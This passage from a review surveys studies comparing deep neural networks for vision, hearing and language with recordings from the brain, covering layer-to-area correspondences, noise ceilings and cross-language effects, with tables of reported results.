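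The average layer was 1.8 for voxels in V1, 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and 4.9 in the lateral occipital complex, an object-selective region further along the stream. These averages cover only the 13% of voxels that the network predicted better than chance. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics of human visual object recognition* (2016) used RSA to search the whole cortex and found a similar progression, with low layers matching only areas at the back of the brain and high layers matching areas further forward. The areas matched by high layers included parts of the dorsal stream, a separate pathway associated with location and action.

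Training is part of the reason that later network layers best predict later visual areas. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) compared how well networks with the same architecture, trained on different tasks, predicted recordings from macaques. For most tasks, the layer that best predicted V4 came later than the one that best predicted V1. For a few tasks, such as finding edges, and in an untrained network, the same layer best predicted both areas.

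A later experiment weakens the idea that each layer corresponds to a visual area. *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (2022) reversed the usual direction of prediction by using a linear mapping to translate fMRI activity into the activations of a chosen layer. The rest of the network then tried to classify the image the person had seen. Classification worked best when the activity entered at a late layer, even for activity from V1. This method measures a different property from the usual one, since entering at a late layer leaves fewer steps in which the network can magnify translation errors. Even so, the match between early layers and early areas, and between late layers and late areas, evidently depends on the test.

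In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on human fMRI responses from V1 to V4. They found that a network can predict responses in these areas without representing them as successive stages. Canatar and colleagues' analysis of regression gives another reason for caution, because early layers predicted V1 well mainly due to how their variance was spread. The match between the order of layers and the order of visual areas they best predict is well replicated, but it is weak evidence that the brain computes in the same sequence.

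### Training without labels

The 2014 networks had success in predicting responses in adult brains, but they were trained on about a million labeled images. This was an objection to using them as models of how the visual system develops, because infants learn to see without such labels. Self-supervised learning, which doesn't require labels, largely removed this objection.

*Self-supervised Neural Network Models of Higher Visual Cortex Development* (Zhuang, Yan and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the work, compared several training objectives using recordings from macaque V4 and IT. Networks trained on single-image tasks, such as restoring the colours of a greyscale photograph or estimating the depth of each pixel, predicted V4 well but not IT. Networks trained to relate many images to each other, as in contrastive learning, predicted both areas, and the best of them did somewhat better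 than a network trained with labels.

*Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream* (Zhuang, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reported that networks trained with contrastive methods predicted responses in several visual areas as well as or better than the best supervised networks. The contrastive networks also produced brain-like representations when trained only on video from cameras on children's heads. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (2022), which found support for contrastive learning in human data, notes that predictivity with the children's video was weaker but mostly held up. It also notes that the contrastive networks in the 2021 macaque study outperformed networks trained to reconstruct their input or predict the next frame of a video. The training objective therefore matters, even though labels are unnecessary.

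In the 2019 experiments, the self-supervised and supervised networks predicted neural responses similarly well, but the self-supervised network's object confusions were less like those of people and monkeys. Adding labels for 3% of the training images, about 36,000 pictures, closed much of this gap.

Architecture seems to matter less than training, at least among successful vision networks. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, Storrs and colleagues (2021) compared nine networks with different designs and measured separately how much task training and reweighting the features to fit brain data contributed. Once trained and fitted, all nine predicted human inferior temporal cortex (IT) about equally well. The designs may differ only in ways that are irrelevant to IT, but the fitting may also have hidden real differences, as it did when Avitan and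 Golan tried to identify a known model from simulated judgements.

### What feedforward networks miss

Most of the networks described so far are *feedforward*, meaning that activity passes through the layers once, in one direction. The ventral stream is also heavily *recurrent*, with connections between neurons in the same area and from later areas back to earlier ones. Recurrence lets the brain keep processing an image after the first wave of activity has reached IT.

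Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream*, looked for images on which this extra processing might matter. They collected hundreds of "challenge" images, in which monkeys and people recognised the object but feedforward networks often failed to. They matched these with control images that were equally easy for the primates but that the networks also handled well. They then recorded from macaque IT and measured how long after each image appeared the neurons' activity was sufficient to identify the object as accurately as the animals did. This took about 30 milliseconds longer for challenge images than for controls.

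Early feedforward networks also predicted the late part of the IT response poorly. Shallow networks with recurrent connections predicted it better, as did very deep feedforward networks. A recurrent network that processes an image for several steps performs the same operations as a deeper feedforward network whose layers share weights. The late response requires more computation than the early networks provided. The timing in the brain makes recurrence the likely source of this extra computation, but the models' scores alone cannot establish this.

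#### Passive and active viewing

In most data sets, the animal or person just looks at the pictures. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* (Fide, Muzellec and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract from Kar's laboratory, compared this with active viewing. Two macaques saw the same 1,320 images, once passively and once while discriminating between objects. The recordings came from 155 reliable IT sites in one animal and 109 in the other.

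Fide and colleagues found that 38 vision networks predicted IT responses better during passive viewing than during the task (t = 15.8, p < 0.001). They had expected the opposite because the networks were trained to recognise objects. The gap was much larger for responses at 170–200 milliseconds than at 70–100 milliseconds. The test treats the 38 networks as the sample, so the small p-value shows that the result is consistent across networks, but not that it would hold for a third monkey. When Fide and colleagues predicted the networks from IT instead, the two conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.577), although the abstract's wording suggests that they did.

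Responses recorded during the task also better predicted which images the animals would find difficult. Applying the learned passive-to-active transformation to the networks' activations improved the networks' predictions of behaviour. The task therefore seems to add something useful to IT that the networks lack. Fide and colleagues describe the discrepancies as modest and still regard passive recordings as valuable for testing the feedforward part of the response.

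#### Where an object appears to be

Both IT and vision networks carry information about an object's position as well as its identity. Normally an object appears to be where it is in the image, so it is impossible to tell whether IT represents the perceived position or merely inherits the position on the retina. *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour et al., 2026), a preprint also from Kar's laboratory, separated these two positions with a visual illusion. After someone watches a pattern drift in one direction for a while, a stationary object appears slightly displaced in the opposite direction.

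Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes, then saw a picture of an object for 100 milliseconds and clicked where they thought its centre had been. Their clicks shifted 0.20 degrees of visual angle to the left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees to the right after leftward motion. For the monkeys, Yakubovskaya and colleagues trained a linear decoder to read the object's horizontal position from IT activity recorded before any exposure to motion, then applied it unchanged to activity recorded afterwards. The decoded position shifted 0.71 degrees to the left after rightward motion and 0.14 degrees to the right after leftward motion, but the rightward shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.33).

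The evidence for the illusion in IT is clear for only one direction. Watching either kind of motion may also have pushed the decoded positions somewhat to the left. Such a shift would cancel out in the difference between the two conditions, which was 0.84 degrees in IT and 0.33 degrees in people.

An ordinary feedforward network cannot show the illusion at all, because it has no memory of what it saw before. Yakubovskaya and colleagues therefore made the units of five networks fade with continued stimulation, at rates measured in IT neurons. The difference in decoded position remained below 0.002 degrees in all five. Two other networks were a fairer test, because they process video and could have developed history-dependent responses by themselves:

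| System | Difference in horizontal position between the two motion directions |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33° |
| Macaque IT | 0.84° |
| Five image networks with fading units | 0.002° or less |
| SlowFast, a video network | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN, a recurrent video network | −0.002° |

Recurrence alone was evidently not enough to produce the shift. Yakubovskaya and colleagues produced it in three image networks by applying a transformation learned from the IT recordings before and after motion. But those recordings already contained the shift, so the result shows only that the networks' features can express it.

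### How much remains unpredicted

On the 2014 recordings, about 52% of the explainable variance in IT and 48% in V4 remained unpredicted. Later estimates are much lower. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved with a stimulus-computable model* gives noise-corrected correlations of 0.88 for IT and 0.95 for V4, using one object-recognition network and previously collected macaque recordings. Squaring these correlations implies that about 23% of the explainable variance in IT and 10% in V4 remained unpredicted. The V4 estimate is uncertain because the correlation's standard deviation was 0.30, and differences in the data and the fitting may account for part of the improvement.

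The available comparisons show more clearly how V1 ranks against other visual areas than what percentage of its response variance can be predicted. The 2024 study of many tasks predicted macaque V1 better than V4. Güçlü and van Gerven likewise obtained median correlations of 0.51 in human V1 and 0.46 in V2, against 0.30 in both V4 and the lateral occipital complex. They did not correct these values for noise, and voxels with cleaner signals tended to have higher scores, so the unexplained variance in the human areas could be mostly noise or mostly a failure of the network.

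There is no settled figure for newer recordings either. Feather and colleagues' estimate for IT uses a different standard, the agreement between animals, and Fide and colleagues call predictivity in their 2026 data modest without stating the variance explained. A small unexplained share would also apply only to the conditions recorded. A network could predict all the explainable variance in responses to unrelated still images and still miss the shift in an object's apparent position, which occurs only after prolonged motion.

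## Predicting responses in auditory cortex

Researchers already knew the main areas of the ventral stream and their order when they first compared it with networks, but they knew much less about how human auditory cortex is organised. Studies of hearing therefore use networks to investigate this organisation, as well as to test whether the findings from vision apply to another sense.

### How sound enters a network

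A digital recording stores sound as a *waveform*, a list of air-pressure measurements. At 16,000 measurements per second, a common rate in speech research, a two-second clip contains 32,000 numbers. Some networks take the waveform as input and learn their own filters. Others take a *spectrogram*, a table of how strong each frequency is at each moment. A *cochleagram* is a similar table that imitates the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound into frequencies. A network that takes a cochleagram as input has the first stage of hearing built in and learns only the later stages.

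### A network for words and music

In *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*, Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018) trained a network on cochleagrams of two-second speech and music clips mixed with background noise. The network had to identify which of 587 words occurred in the middle of each speech clip and which of 41 genres each music clip belonged to. The researchers chose the genre task mainly because genre labels exist for millions of recordings.

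Kell and colleagues tried nearly 200 architectures on the speech and music tasks separately, and the same 12-layer design did best on both. They then built versions in which the two tasks shared some of the early layers. Two entirely separate networks did better than one that shared every layer before the final classification, but sharing only the first seven layers barely reduced accuracy. They chose this version, in which separate branches for speech and music follow the shared layers. Human auditory cortex also seems to have partly separate regions for speech and music outside its primary area. The similarity is suggestive, but the position of the branch point partly reflects the researchers' decision to share as many layers as they could without a significant loss of accuracy.

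The finished network did both tasks about as well as people. When Kell and colleagues varied the type and loudness of background noise, the network and 18 listeners misheard more words in largely the same conditions (r² = 0.92). The amount of distortion in the cochleagram predicted the listeners' accuracy much less well (r² = 0.37). In the genre task, the network's confusions were less like people's (r² = 0.25). Kell and colleagues caution that any system with human-level accuracy might make similar errors because some conditions are harder than others.

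The researchers compared the network with the brain using fMRI responses from eight people to 165 everyday sounds, of which 113 were neither speech nor music. They averaged each unit's activation over the clip and fitted encoding models on half of the sounds. On the other half, the network explained 69.9% of the explainable variance in the median voxel. The much simpler standard model of auditory cortex, a single bank of filters that detect patterns of change across time and frequency, explained 55.1%. The same network with random weights did worse than the filter bank, so the network's advantage depended on training.

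#### Layers and areas

Middle layers best predicted primary auditory cortex, and later layers best predicted the areas around it. The pattern remained when Kell and colleagues left out speech and music, but it was absent in the untrained network. In vision, early layers best predict the primary area, V1. Kell and colleagues suggest that primary auditory cortex comes later in its pathway than V1 because auditory signals pass through more structures before reaching the cortex. They found no compelling evidence in people for the three cortical stages that anatomists describe in other animals.

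Kell and colleagues also used the network to form a new hypothesis about auditory cortex. The network's later layers were better than its middle layers at separating words from noise, and they responded less to sounds with steady, noise-like statistics than to more variable ones. The researchers tested whether regions of auditory cortex differed in the same way, again leaving out speech and music. Primary cortex responded about equally to both kinds of sound, but the surrounding areas responded less to the steady ones. This is better evidence for the model than another high regression score would be, because the prediction concerned a specific property of the cortex and required no fitting to the recordings.

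Networks that performed better on their task also predicted brain responses better, as in the 2014 study of vision. Across 798 networks (57 architectures, each at 14 points in training), the rank correlation between accuracy and variance explained was 0.87 for the word task and 0.85 for the genre task. Many of these networks were only partly trained, so the correlation doesn't show that making an already accurate network more accurate would improve its predictions.

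### Nineteen audio models

Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, tested whether these results hold for other networks. They collected nine publicly available models built for engineering purposes and trained ten of their own. The brain data were the recordings from the 2018 study and new ones from 20 other people who heard the same 165 sounds.

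Fifteen of the 19 models predicted the responses better than the filter bank. The other four were all engineering models, a group that included systems for recognising speech, captioning audio, separating overlapping voices and removing noise from speech. The engineering models differed in architecture, task and training data, so the comparison cannot show why some failed to beat the filter bank. All three speech recognisers, including a version of wav2vec 2.0, did worse than each of Tuckute and colleagues' ten main models. When the researchers scrambled the weights within each layer, no model beat the filter bank.

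The speech recognisers may have done poorly because engineers usually train them on clean recordings. Tuckute and colleagues retrained two of their architectures to recognise words or speakers without background sound. Predictions became worse for both architectures, both tasks and both sets of brain recordings, whether measured by regression or RSA. They became worse for responses selective for pitch and music as well as for those selective for speech. People usually hear sounds against a background, so a network trained to do the same may need features more like theirs.

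The training task also affected how well networks predicted brain responses. Tuckute and colleagues used clips of speech over background sounds, each labelled with the word, the speaker and the background sound, so networks could learn different tasks from identical audio. Training on words or speakers generally gave the best predictions of a speech-selective component of the fMRI responses, and training on background sounds gave the best predictions of the components selective for pitch and music. A network trained on all three tasks predicted each component about as well as the best single-task network and had the highest overall prediction score. It was slightly less accurate on each task than a network trained on that task alone, so accuracy on a single task doesn't fully indicate how well a network will predict brain responses.

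Regression and RSA gave mostly the same ranking of the models. Under regression, most models explained between 60% and 75% of the explainable variance, but under RSA, all the models were far below the noise ceiling and not much better than the filter bank.

Both measures matched primary auditory cortex with earlier layers and the areas outside it with later ones. The best-matching layer for a given area often differed between the measures (R² = 0.21), even though each measure's results were consistent across the two sets of recordings (R² = 0.87 and 0.94). The general order is therefore more trustworthy than the match between any one layer and one area. Tuckute and colleagues add that this order need not mean that the cortex processes sound in strictly successive stages.

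Single neurons may be harder to predict than voxels, a question that *Deep Neural Networks Explain Spiking Activity in Auditory Cortex* addresses. Networks can respond almost identically to two stimuli that people would not recognise as the same thing, and scores based only on natural sounds would miss this.

### Speech models that learn without labels

The speech model wav2vec 2.0 is self-supervised. Its convolutional layers turn the waveform into a list of numbers every 20 milliseconds. During training, parts of this sequence are hidden, and the transformer layers, of which the basic version has 12, use the surrounding speech to pick each missing part from a set of candidates.

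Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*, trained versions of wav2vec 2.0 on 600 hours of speech, which they consider comparable to what an infant hears while learning a language. They compared these versions with fMRI recordings from 412 English, French and Mandarin speakers who listened to audiobooks in their native language. The model predicted activity in nearly all cortical areas, and did best in auditory cortex. Early transformer layers best predicted the primary and secondary auditory areas, and deeper layers best predicted areas of the temporal and frontal lobes associated with language. Training with labels for individual speech sounds gave no advantage, as the average correlation was 0.002 lower.

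However, much of the score did not depend on learning about speech. In two regions of the temporal lobe that respond to speech, an untrained version reached 67% of the score of the version trained on the listener's language, and a version trained only on non-speech sounds reached 87%. The full model also left much of the cortical response unexplained. Its scores averaged 19% of the noise ceiling across the brain and rose to 74% in Heschl's gyrus, the site of primary auditory cortex.

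How well these models compare with other networks depends on the test. Wav2vec 2.0 was among the weaker models that Tuckute and colleagues compared, but they tested a version trained to transcribe clean speech, and most of their test sounds were not speech. By contrast, *Neural encoding of auditory processing in schizophrenia* cites a benchmark in which the middle layers of self-supervised speech models predicted cortical responses better than supervised audio networks and simple acoustic features did. A model may predict responses to stories well and still be a poor model of hearing in general.

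#### Recordings from the surface of the brain

*Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues, 2023) used ECoG recordings from nine people who heard 599 English sentences. HuBERT, another self-supervised network that learns to fill in hidden speech, predicted the responses best. Li and colleagues compared it with a strong baseline that combined the spectrogram with pitch, loudness and phonetic features.

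In the superior temporal gyrus, which borders primary auditory cortex and responds strongly to speech, HuBERT's tenth transformer layer explained 23% more variance than the baseline. In Heschl's gyrus, its advantage was only 3.4% and not statistically significant. Millet and colleagues' high score for the same area is consistent with this, since hand-chosen features may predict primary cortex about as well as a network can. Li and colleagues also report that early layers match responses in the auditory nerve and midbrain, but they simulated those responses, so that part of the study compares one model with another.

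They also investigated why deep layers predict the superior temporal gyrus well. In a transformer, each position in the sequence draws information from other positions, with weights that depend on the input. HuBERT's deeper layers drew more on the preceding phonemes and syllables, and layers that did this more predicted the superior temporal gyrus better. An untrained copy had no such tendency. The comparison involves only 12 layers, and their other properties also change with depth, so the evidence that this use of context causes the better predictions is only suggestive.

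#### Does the listener's own language matter?

Millet and colleagues found that a model trained on the listener's language predicted brain responses better than one trained on another language. The average correlation differed by only 0.002, but with 412 people, the difference was highly statistically significant.

Li and colleagues found a larger effect when they also recorded from three Mandarin speakers. Both groups heard both languages, and neither understood the other's. In English speakers, HuBERT trained on English predicted responses to English better than responses to Mandarin. At the end of the convolutional layers, the gap was 16% of the variance explained by the baseline, and it grew to 31% by the tenth transformer layer. In Mandarin speakers, a Mandarin-trained model predicted responses to Mandarin better, and the gap grew from 29% to 41%. A model based only on the spectrogram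 showed no significant difference between the languages in either group.

Neither study fully separates the listener's language from the language of the recording. In Millet and colleagues' experiment, everyone heard their native language, so the better model had also been trained on the language of the recording. Li and colleagues' main comparisons pair each model with listeners who share its language and vary the language of the speech. In both cases, a model might do better because it represents its own language in more detail. A more direct test would compare how well one model predicts responses to the same speech in people who do and do not understand it.

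### Everyday conversation

Audiobooks and recorded sentences are tidier than ordinary conversation and involve only listening. *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space captures the neural basis* (2025) used ECoG recordings from four epilepsy patients as they talked freely with family, friends and hospital staff. The recordings contain about 50 hours each of listening and speaking, with some 520,000 words in total.

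The model was Whisper, a network that transcribes speech. Its first half, the encoder, processes sound, and its second half, the decoder, produces text. For every word, the researchers took acoustic features from the encoder's input layer, speech features from its top layer and language features from the decoder. They fitted a separate encoding model for each electrode at many moments from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after. The table gives the number of electrodes, out of 644 in the left hemisphere, whose activity each set of features predicted significantly:

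| Features from Whisper | While listening | While speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | 46 | 64 |
| Speech | 186 | 274 |
| Language | 135 | 154 |

Speech features better predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus and in areas that control the mouth and throat. Language features better predicted activity in higher-level areas, such as the inferior frontal gyrus. Many electrodes carried both kinds of information, which is evidence against a strict division of labour between areas. When people spoke, language features predicted activity first and speech features followed, both before the word began. When people listened, speech features came first and language features followed, both after the word began.

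*A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space captures the neural basis* reports correlations of up to 0.50 on conversations left out of the fitting. Each conversation was unique, so the researchers could not average repeated responses to estimate the usual noise ceiling. This makes it hard to know how close the correlations are to the best possible.

### Sound or meaning

A speech model that doesn't represent meaning can still predict responses in brain areas that process meaning, because the sound of natural speech is correlated with its content. Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* by removing simple features of the text, sound and visual input from the models' representations. They then measured how well the remainder predicted fMRI responses to reading and listening.

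Without these simple features, text models predicted early sensory areas less well but still predicted later language areas significantly. Speech models still predicted early auditory areas well but lost all their predictive power in later language areas, so their success there had depended on the simple features. In early auditory areas, speech models must represent something beyond the removed features, so "acoustic" information there must include more than those features.

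Removing a feature also removes anything correlated with it, possibly including some information about meaning. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the text models went through a similar procedure and still predicted the language areas. Millet and colleagues also acknowledge that wav2vec 2.0 encodes much less about meaning than text models do. They speculate that the model learns only short-term patterns in speech, whereas understanding a story requires connections over longer stretches.

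Whisper's training involves words more directly, since it learns to produce transcripts. *Deep-learning models reveal how context and listener attention shape electrophysiological correlates* found that adding activity from Whisper's layers improved predictions of EEG responses based on the spectrogram, the loudness of the speech and the unexpectedness of each word. Deeper layers predicted the responses better. But the unexpectedness of words also improved predictions based on Whisper's activity, so that activity did not capture all of the brain's response to words.

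The conversation study does not show that a model can get this missing information from sound alone. To obtain language features unaffected by the audio, the researchers disconnected Whisper's decoder from the encoder and gave it the written transcript. This effectively made the decoder a text model, and GPT-2 gave similar results. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) and *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) instead address the problem by training speech models further on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories.

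## Predicting responses to language

Text models take in only written words, yet their activations predict responses in language areas even when people listen rather than read. To test this, researchers first have to match the activations to the brain recording in time, because the activations come word by word, whereas a scanner or an electrode takes measurements at regular intervals.

### Matching words to moments

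For a spoken story, researchers mark when each word begins. If the model splits a word into several pieces, or *tokens*, they often average the tokens' activations. ECoG is fast enough for them to relate these activations to the brain signal at a chosen delay, such as 200 milliseconds after the word begins.

In fMRI, the blood response to a word builds up and fades over many seconds, so the responses to successive words overlap. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, accounted for this overlap in their main analysis by treating each feature of the model as a series of pulses. Each word had one pulse at its start, with a height equal to the feature's value for that word. They replaced each pulse with a standard curve for the rise and fall of the blood response, called the *haemodynamic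 response function*. They then added up the overlapping curves and took the total at the time of each image, which gave one row of features per image for the regression.

Their other method does not assume a standard curve. They averaged the features of all the words that began during the same two-second image and predicted the brain signal y at time t from these averages at five delays:

y(t) = Σ_d x(t − d) · b_d, with d = 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds

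Here x(t − d) is the list of averaged features d seconds earlier, and b_d is the list of weights for that delay. The regression can fit a different time course for each brain area, but it has five times as many weights. Yang and colleagues tried this on one layer of one model and got similar brain maps with slightly lower scores.

### How much of the response text models predict

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 43 models predict three sets of brain recordings. The simplest models, such as GloVe, give each word the same list of numbers wherever it appears. In the recurrent networks and transformers, a word's activations also depend on the words around it. The researchers used only recordings from the language network, which they located in each person by comparing responses to sentences and to strings of nonwords. They fitted an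 encoding model to predict the responses from each layer's activations. A model's score was the correlation between its best layer's predictions and the held-out responses, divided by the noise ceiling.

The largest version of GPT-2, called GPT-2 XL, did best overall:

| Recordings | Task | Noise ceiling (correlation) | GPT-2 XL's share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, short passages | reading, one sentence at a time | 0.32 | close to 100% |
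| ECoG, separate sentences | reading, one word at a time | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| fMRI, five-minute stories | listening | 0.20 | 32% |

Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the best models predict nearly 100% of the explainable variance in responses to sentences, but the explainable variance, the part that the recordings measure reliably, was small. A ceiling correlation of 0.32 corresponds to about 10% of the total variance in the recordings, and a ceiling of 0.17 to about 3%. By comparison, Schrimpf and colleagues cite a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from monkey IT.

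The models predicted responses to stories much less accurately than responses to sentences. Their score for stories, 32% of the ceiling, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 and roughly a tenth of the explainable variance. Schrimpf and colleagues suggest that stories require listeners to connect information over longer stretches than the models handled well.

The models ranked fairly consistently across recordings. Scores on the passages correlated at 0.50 with scores on the ECoG sentences and at 0.63 with scores on the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to score higher, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain also predicts the next word.

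#### When word and context features appear

*Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) used a much larger group of 102 adults, who read 400 separate Dutch sentences in two one-hour sessions, one with fMRI and one with MEG. It compared three sets of features. A vision network trained to recognise written characters represented the appearance of the words, the input layer of a transformer represented each word regardless of context, and the ninth of the transformer's 12 layers represented each word in its context.

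In the MEG data, the visual features predicted activity best in V1, about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared. The word features began to predict better than the visual ones at around 200 milliseconds, in an area on the underside of the left temporal lobe, and their advantage peaked at around 400 milliseconds in temporal and frontal areas. The context features improved predictions further across much of both hemispheres, and this improvement peaked at about one second. By then, even V1 was easier to predict from word and context features than from visual ones. Caucheteux and King suggest that later areas may be sending signals back to V1.

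The scores were again low in absolute terms. The context features reached an average correlation of 0.048 in fMRI and 0.041 in MEG. To estimate the ceiling, Caucheteux and King predicted each person's responses from those of all the others, which gave 0.060 for fMRI and 0.020 for MEG. The model's MEG score was about twice the estimated ceiling, which can be too low because other people's recordings are noisy too.

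### Do a model's layers follow the brain's timing?

In all of these studies, the middle layers of a language model usually predict brain activity best. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) looked at *when* each layer predicts it best. Nine epilepsy patients with ECoG electrodes listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. Seven of them had electrodes in the four areas the researchers had chosen.

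Goldstein and colleagues gave the transcript to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and compressed each layer's activations to 50 numbers per word. For every electrode and layer, they fitted encoding models at 161 time points around the start of each word, much as in the study of everyday conversation. They averaged the results over the electrodes in each brain area and noted when each layer's predictions were most accurate.

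In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, early layers predicted activity best near the start of the word and deeper layers did so later. The correlation between a layer's depth and the timing of its peak was 0.85. This figure is for the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had ranked as the most likely continuation, but Goldstein and colleagues report the same pattern for words it failed to predict. They also replicated it with Llama 2, a newer model with 32 layers. The other areas, again for correctly predicted words, gave these results:

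| Area | Electrodes | Correlation between layer depth and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near early auditory cortex | 28 | no clear pattern |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

The layers' peak times were most spread out in the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe. The first layer's predictions there were most accurate about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and the last layer's about 400 milliseconds after. A peak before the word may mean that the brain anticipates it, or that the activations still contain information about earlier words. Goldstein and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

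They tested a simpler account, in which early layers mostly represent the previous word, late layers mostly represent the current one, and the layers between mix the two. They built thousands of sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in varying proportions. The real layers followed the brain's timing significantly more closely than these blends did. The researchers also tried hand-built features for speech sounds, word parts, syntax and meaning, which predicted the recordings less well and showed no significant order in time. However, a test with four levels is much less likely to detect an order than one with 48 layers.

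A correlation of 0.85 across 48 layers is weaker evidence than it would be if the layers were independent. Each transformer layer makes a limited change to the output of the one before, so neighbouring layers are similar and tend to peak at similar times. The effect also appeared in a statistical model that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients. This is better evidence, although it comes from few patients and a single story.

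The two systems could share an order and still work differently. GPT-2 passes each word through a stack of different layers, while the brain signals in this study came from one area at successive moments. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that such an area may work more like a recurrent network.

#### Layers and brain areas

Other researchers have claimed that the order of the layers matches a hierarchy of brain areas rather than a sequence in time, with deeper layers best predicting areas further from the senses. Yang and colleagues tested this with fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers, who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language. The main model was multilingual BERT, a 12-layer transformer trained on many languages to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The researchers divided the brain into 416 regions and computed a score for every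 layer in every region.

For most pairs of layers, the scores did not differ significantly in most regions. Each region had a best layer, which was usually the same when Yang and colleagues resampled the participants. But the best layer did not change progressively from sensory areas to higher-level ones, and the map of best layers differed from one language to another. The activations changed considerably from layer to layer, so the similar scores were not due to near-identical layers. In English, GPT-2 gave much the same result. A larger model, Mistral, had clearer differences between layers, but only in some regions and without the expected progression.

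The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The sequence of peaks that Goldstein and colleagues found lasts about half a second, while each fMRI image in the later study covers two seconds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI may miss such fast changes. Their scores were also very low, with a highest network average of 0.038, so differences between layers would be hard to detect. Their results count against the claim that each stage of a language model corresponds to its own part of cortex, but do not rule out the claim that deeper layers match later activity within an area. The evidence for that second claim comes mainly from ECoG in small groups of patients.

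### Other languages

Most studies of language models and the brain have used English. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, asked whether the models' success depends on the language, using the same *Little Prince* recordings. They compared seven models, including two of the same size and architecture. About 90% of the training text of LLaMA-2-7B was English, while about 55% of Baichuan2-7B's was Chinese. The table gives scores in the language network as a share of the noise ceiling, with two multilingual models for comparison:

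| Model | English speakers | Chinese speakers | French speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, mostly English | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B, mostly Chinese | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R, multilingual | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| BLOOM-7B, multilingual | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Each model predicted brain responses best in speakers of its main training language. Each language was recorded at a different institution, so differences between columns could reflect the scanner or the participants. But this cannot explain why the order of English and Chinese reverses between the first two rows, because both models were scored on the same recordings. This is fairly strong evidence that training data matter, although the two models' training texts may also differ in quality.

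The paper's title rules out typology, the grammatical similarity of languages, more firmly than its results do. Guo and colleagues measured grammatical distance as the share of up to 195 features on which two languages differ, which is 0.21 for English and French and 0.48 for English and Chinese. For the models trained mainly on English, scores fell as this distance grew, even after the researchers accounted for the amount of training text in each language. They call this result provisional because three languages provide almost no independent data points.

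Guo and colleagues also found that the best layer depends partly on how a model splits text into tokens. In XLM-R, which has 24 layers, scores peaked at layer 15 for English and layer 18 for Chinese. The model uses about 2.4 tokens per Chinese word and 1.4 per English word, so it may take more layers to assemble a Chinese word. The difference in token counts accounted for up to about 60% of the shift in the best layer. Part of the apparent difference in how brains process the two languages may therefore come from the model's tokenization.

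The encoding models also carried over between languages to some extent. When Guo and colleagues tested a model fitted to English speakers, it kept 73% of its usual performance on French speakers and 52% on Chinese speakers. They cite a 2025 study by Andrea de Varda and others that found such transfer across 21 languages.

### Speaking as well as listening

In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026) scanned seven Japanese speakers with fMRI while each discussed everyday subjects with a partner outside the scanner. They divided the transcript into one-second segments and gave each segment, with up to 32 seconds of the preceding conversation, to three language models. They fitted separate encoding models for the participant's own speech and the partner's, using delays of two to nine seconds to account for the lag in the blood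 response.

The models predicted activity across much of the cortex during both speaking and listening. Scores increased with the amount of preceding conversation and peaked at the middle layers for both activities. Across layers, the models consistently predicted activity well in areas that control movement during speaking and in auditory areas during listening. The earlier ECoG study of conversations, which used Whisper, had also linked both activities to language features. fMRI separates speaking from listening less cleanly than ECoG because, when speakers take short turns, an image taken while someone listens still contains the blood response to what that person has just said.

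Nakagi and colleagues also tested whether *intrinsic dimension* could explain why middle layers predict the brain well. A layer's intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which its activations vary, once curved patterns are taken into account. A layer with a high intrinsic dimension can represent more kinds of difference between inputs. In the dialogue data, layers with a higher intrinsic dimension tended to predict the brain better when the models received at least four seconds of context. Yang and colleagues did not find this relationship in multilingual BERT, whose intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10 while its middle layers predicted the brain best. They gave that model only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and the difference in context may be one reason for the different results.

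### Word meaning or sentence structure

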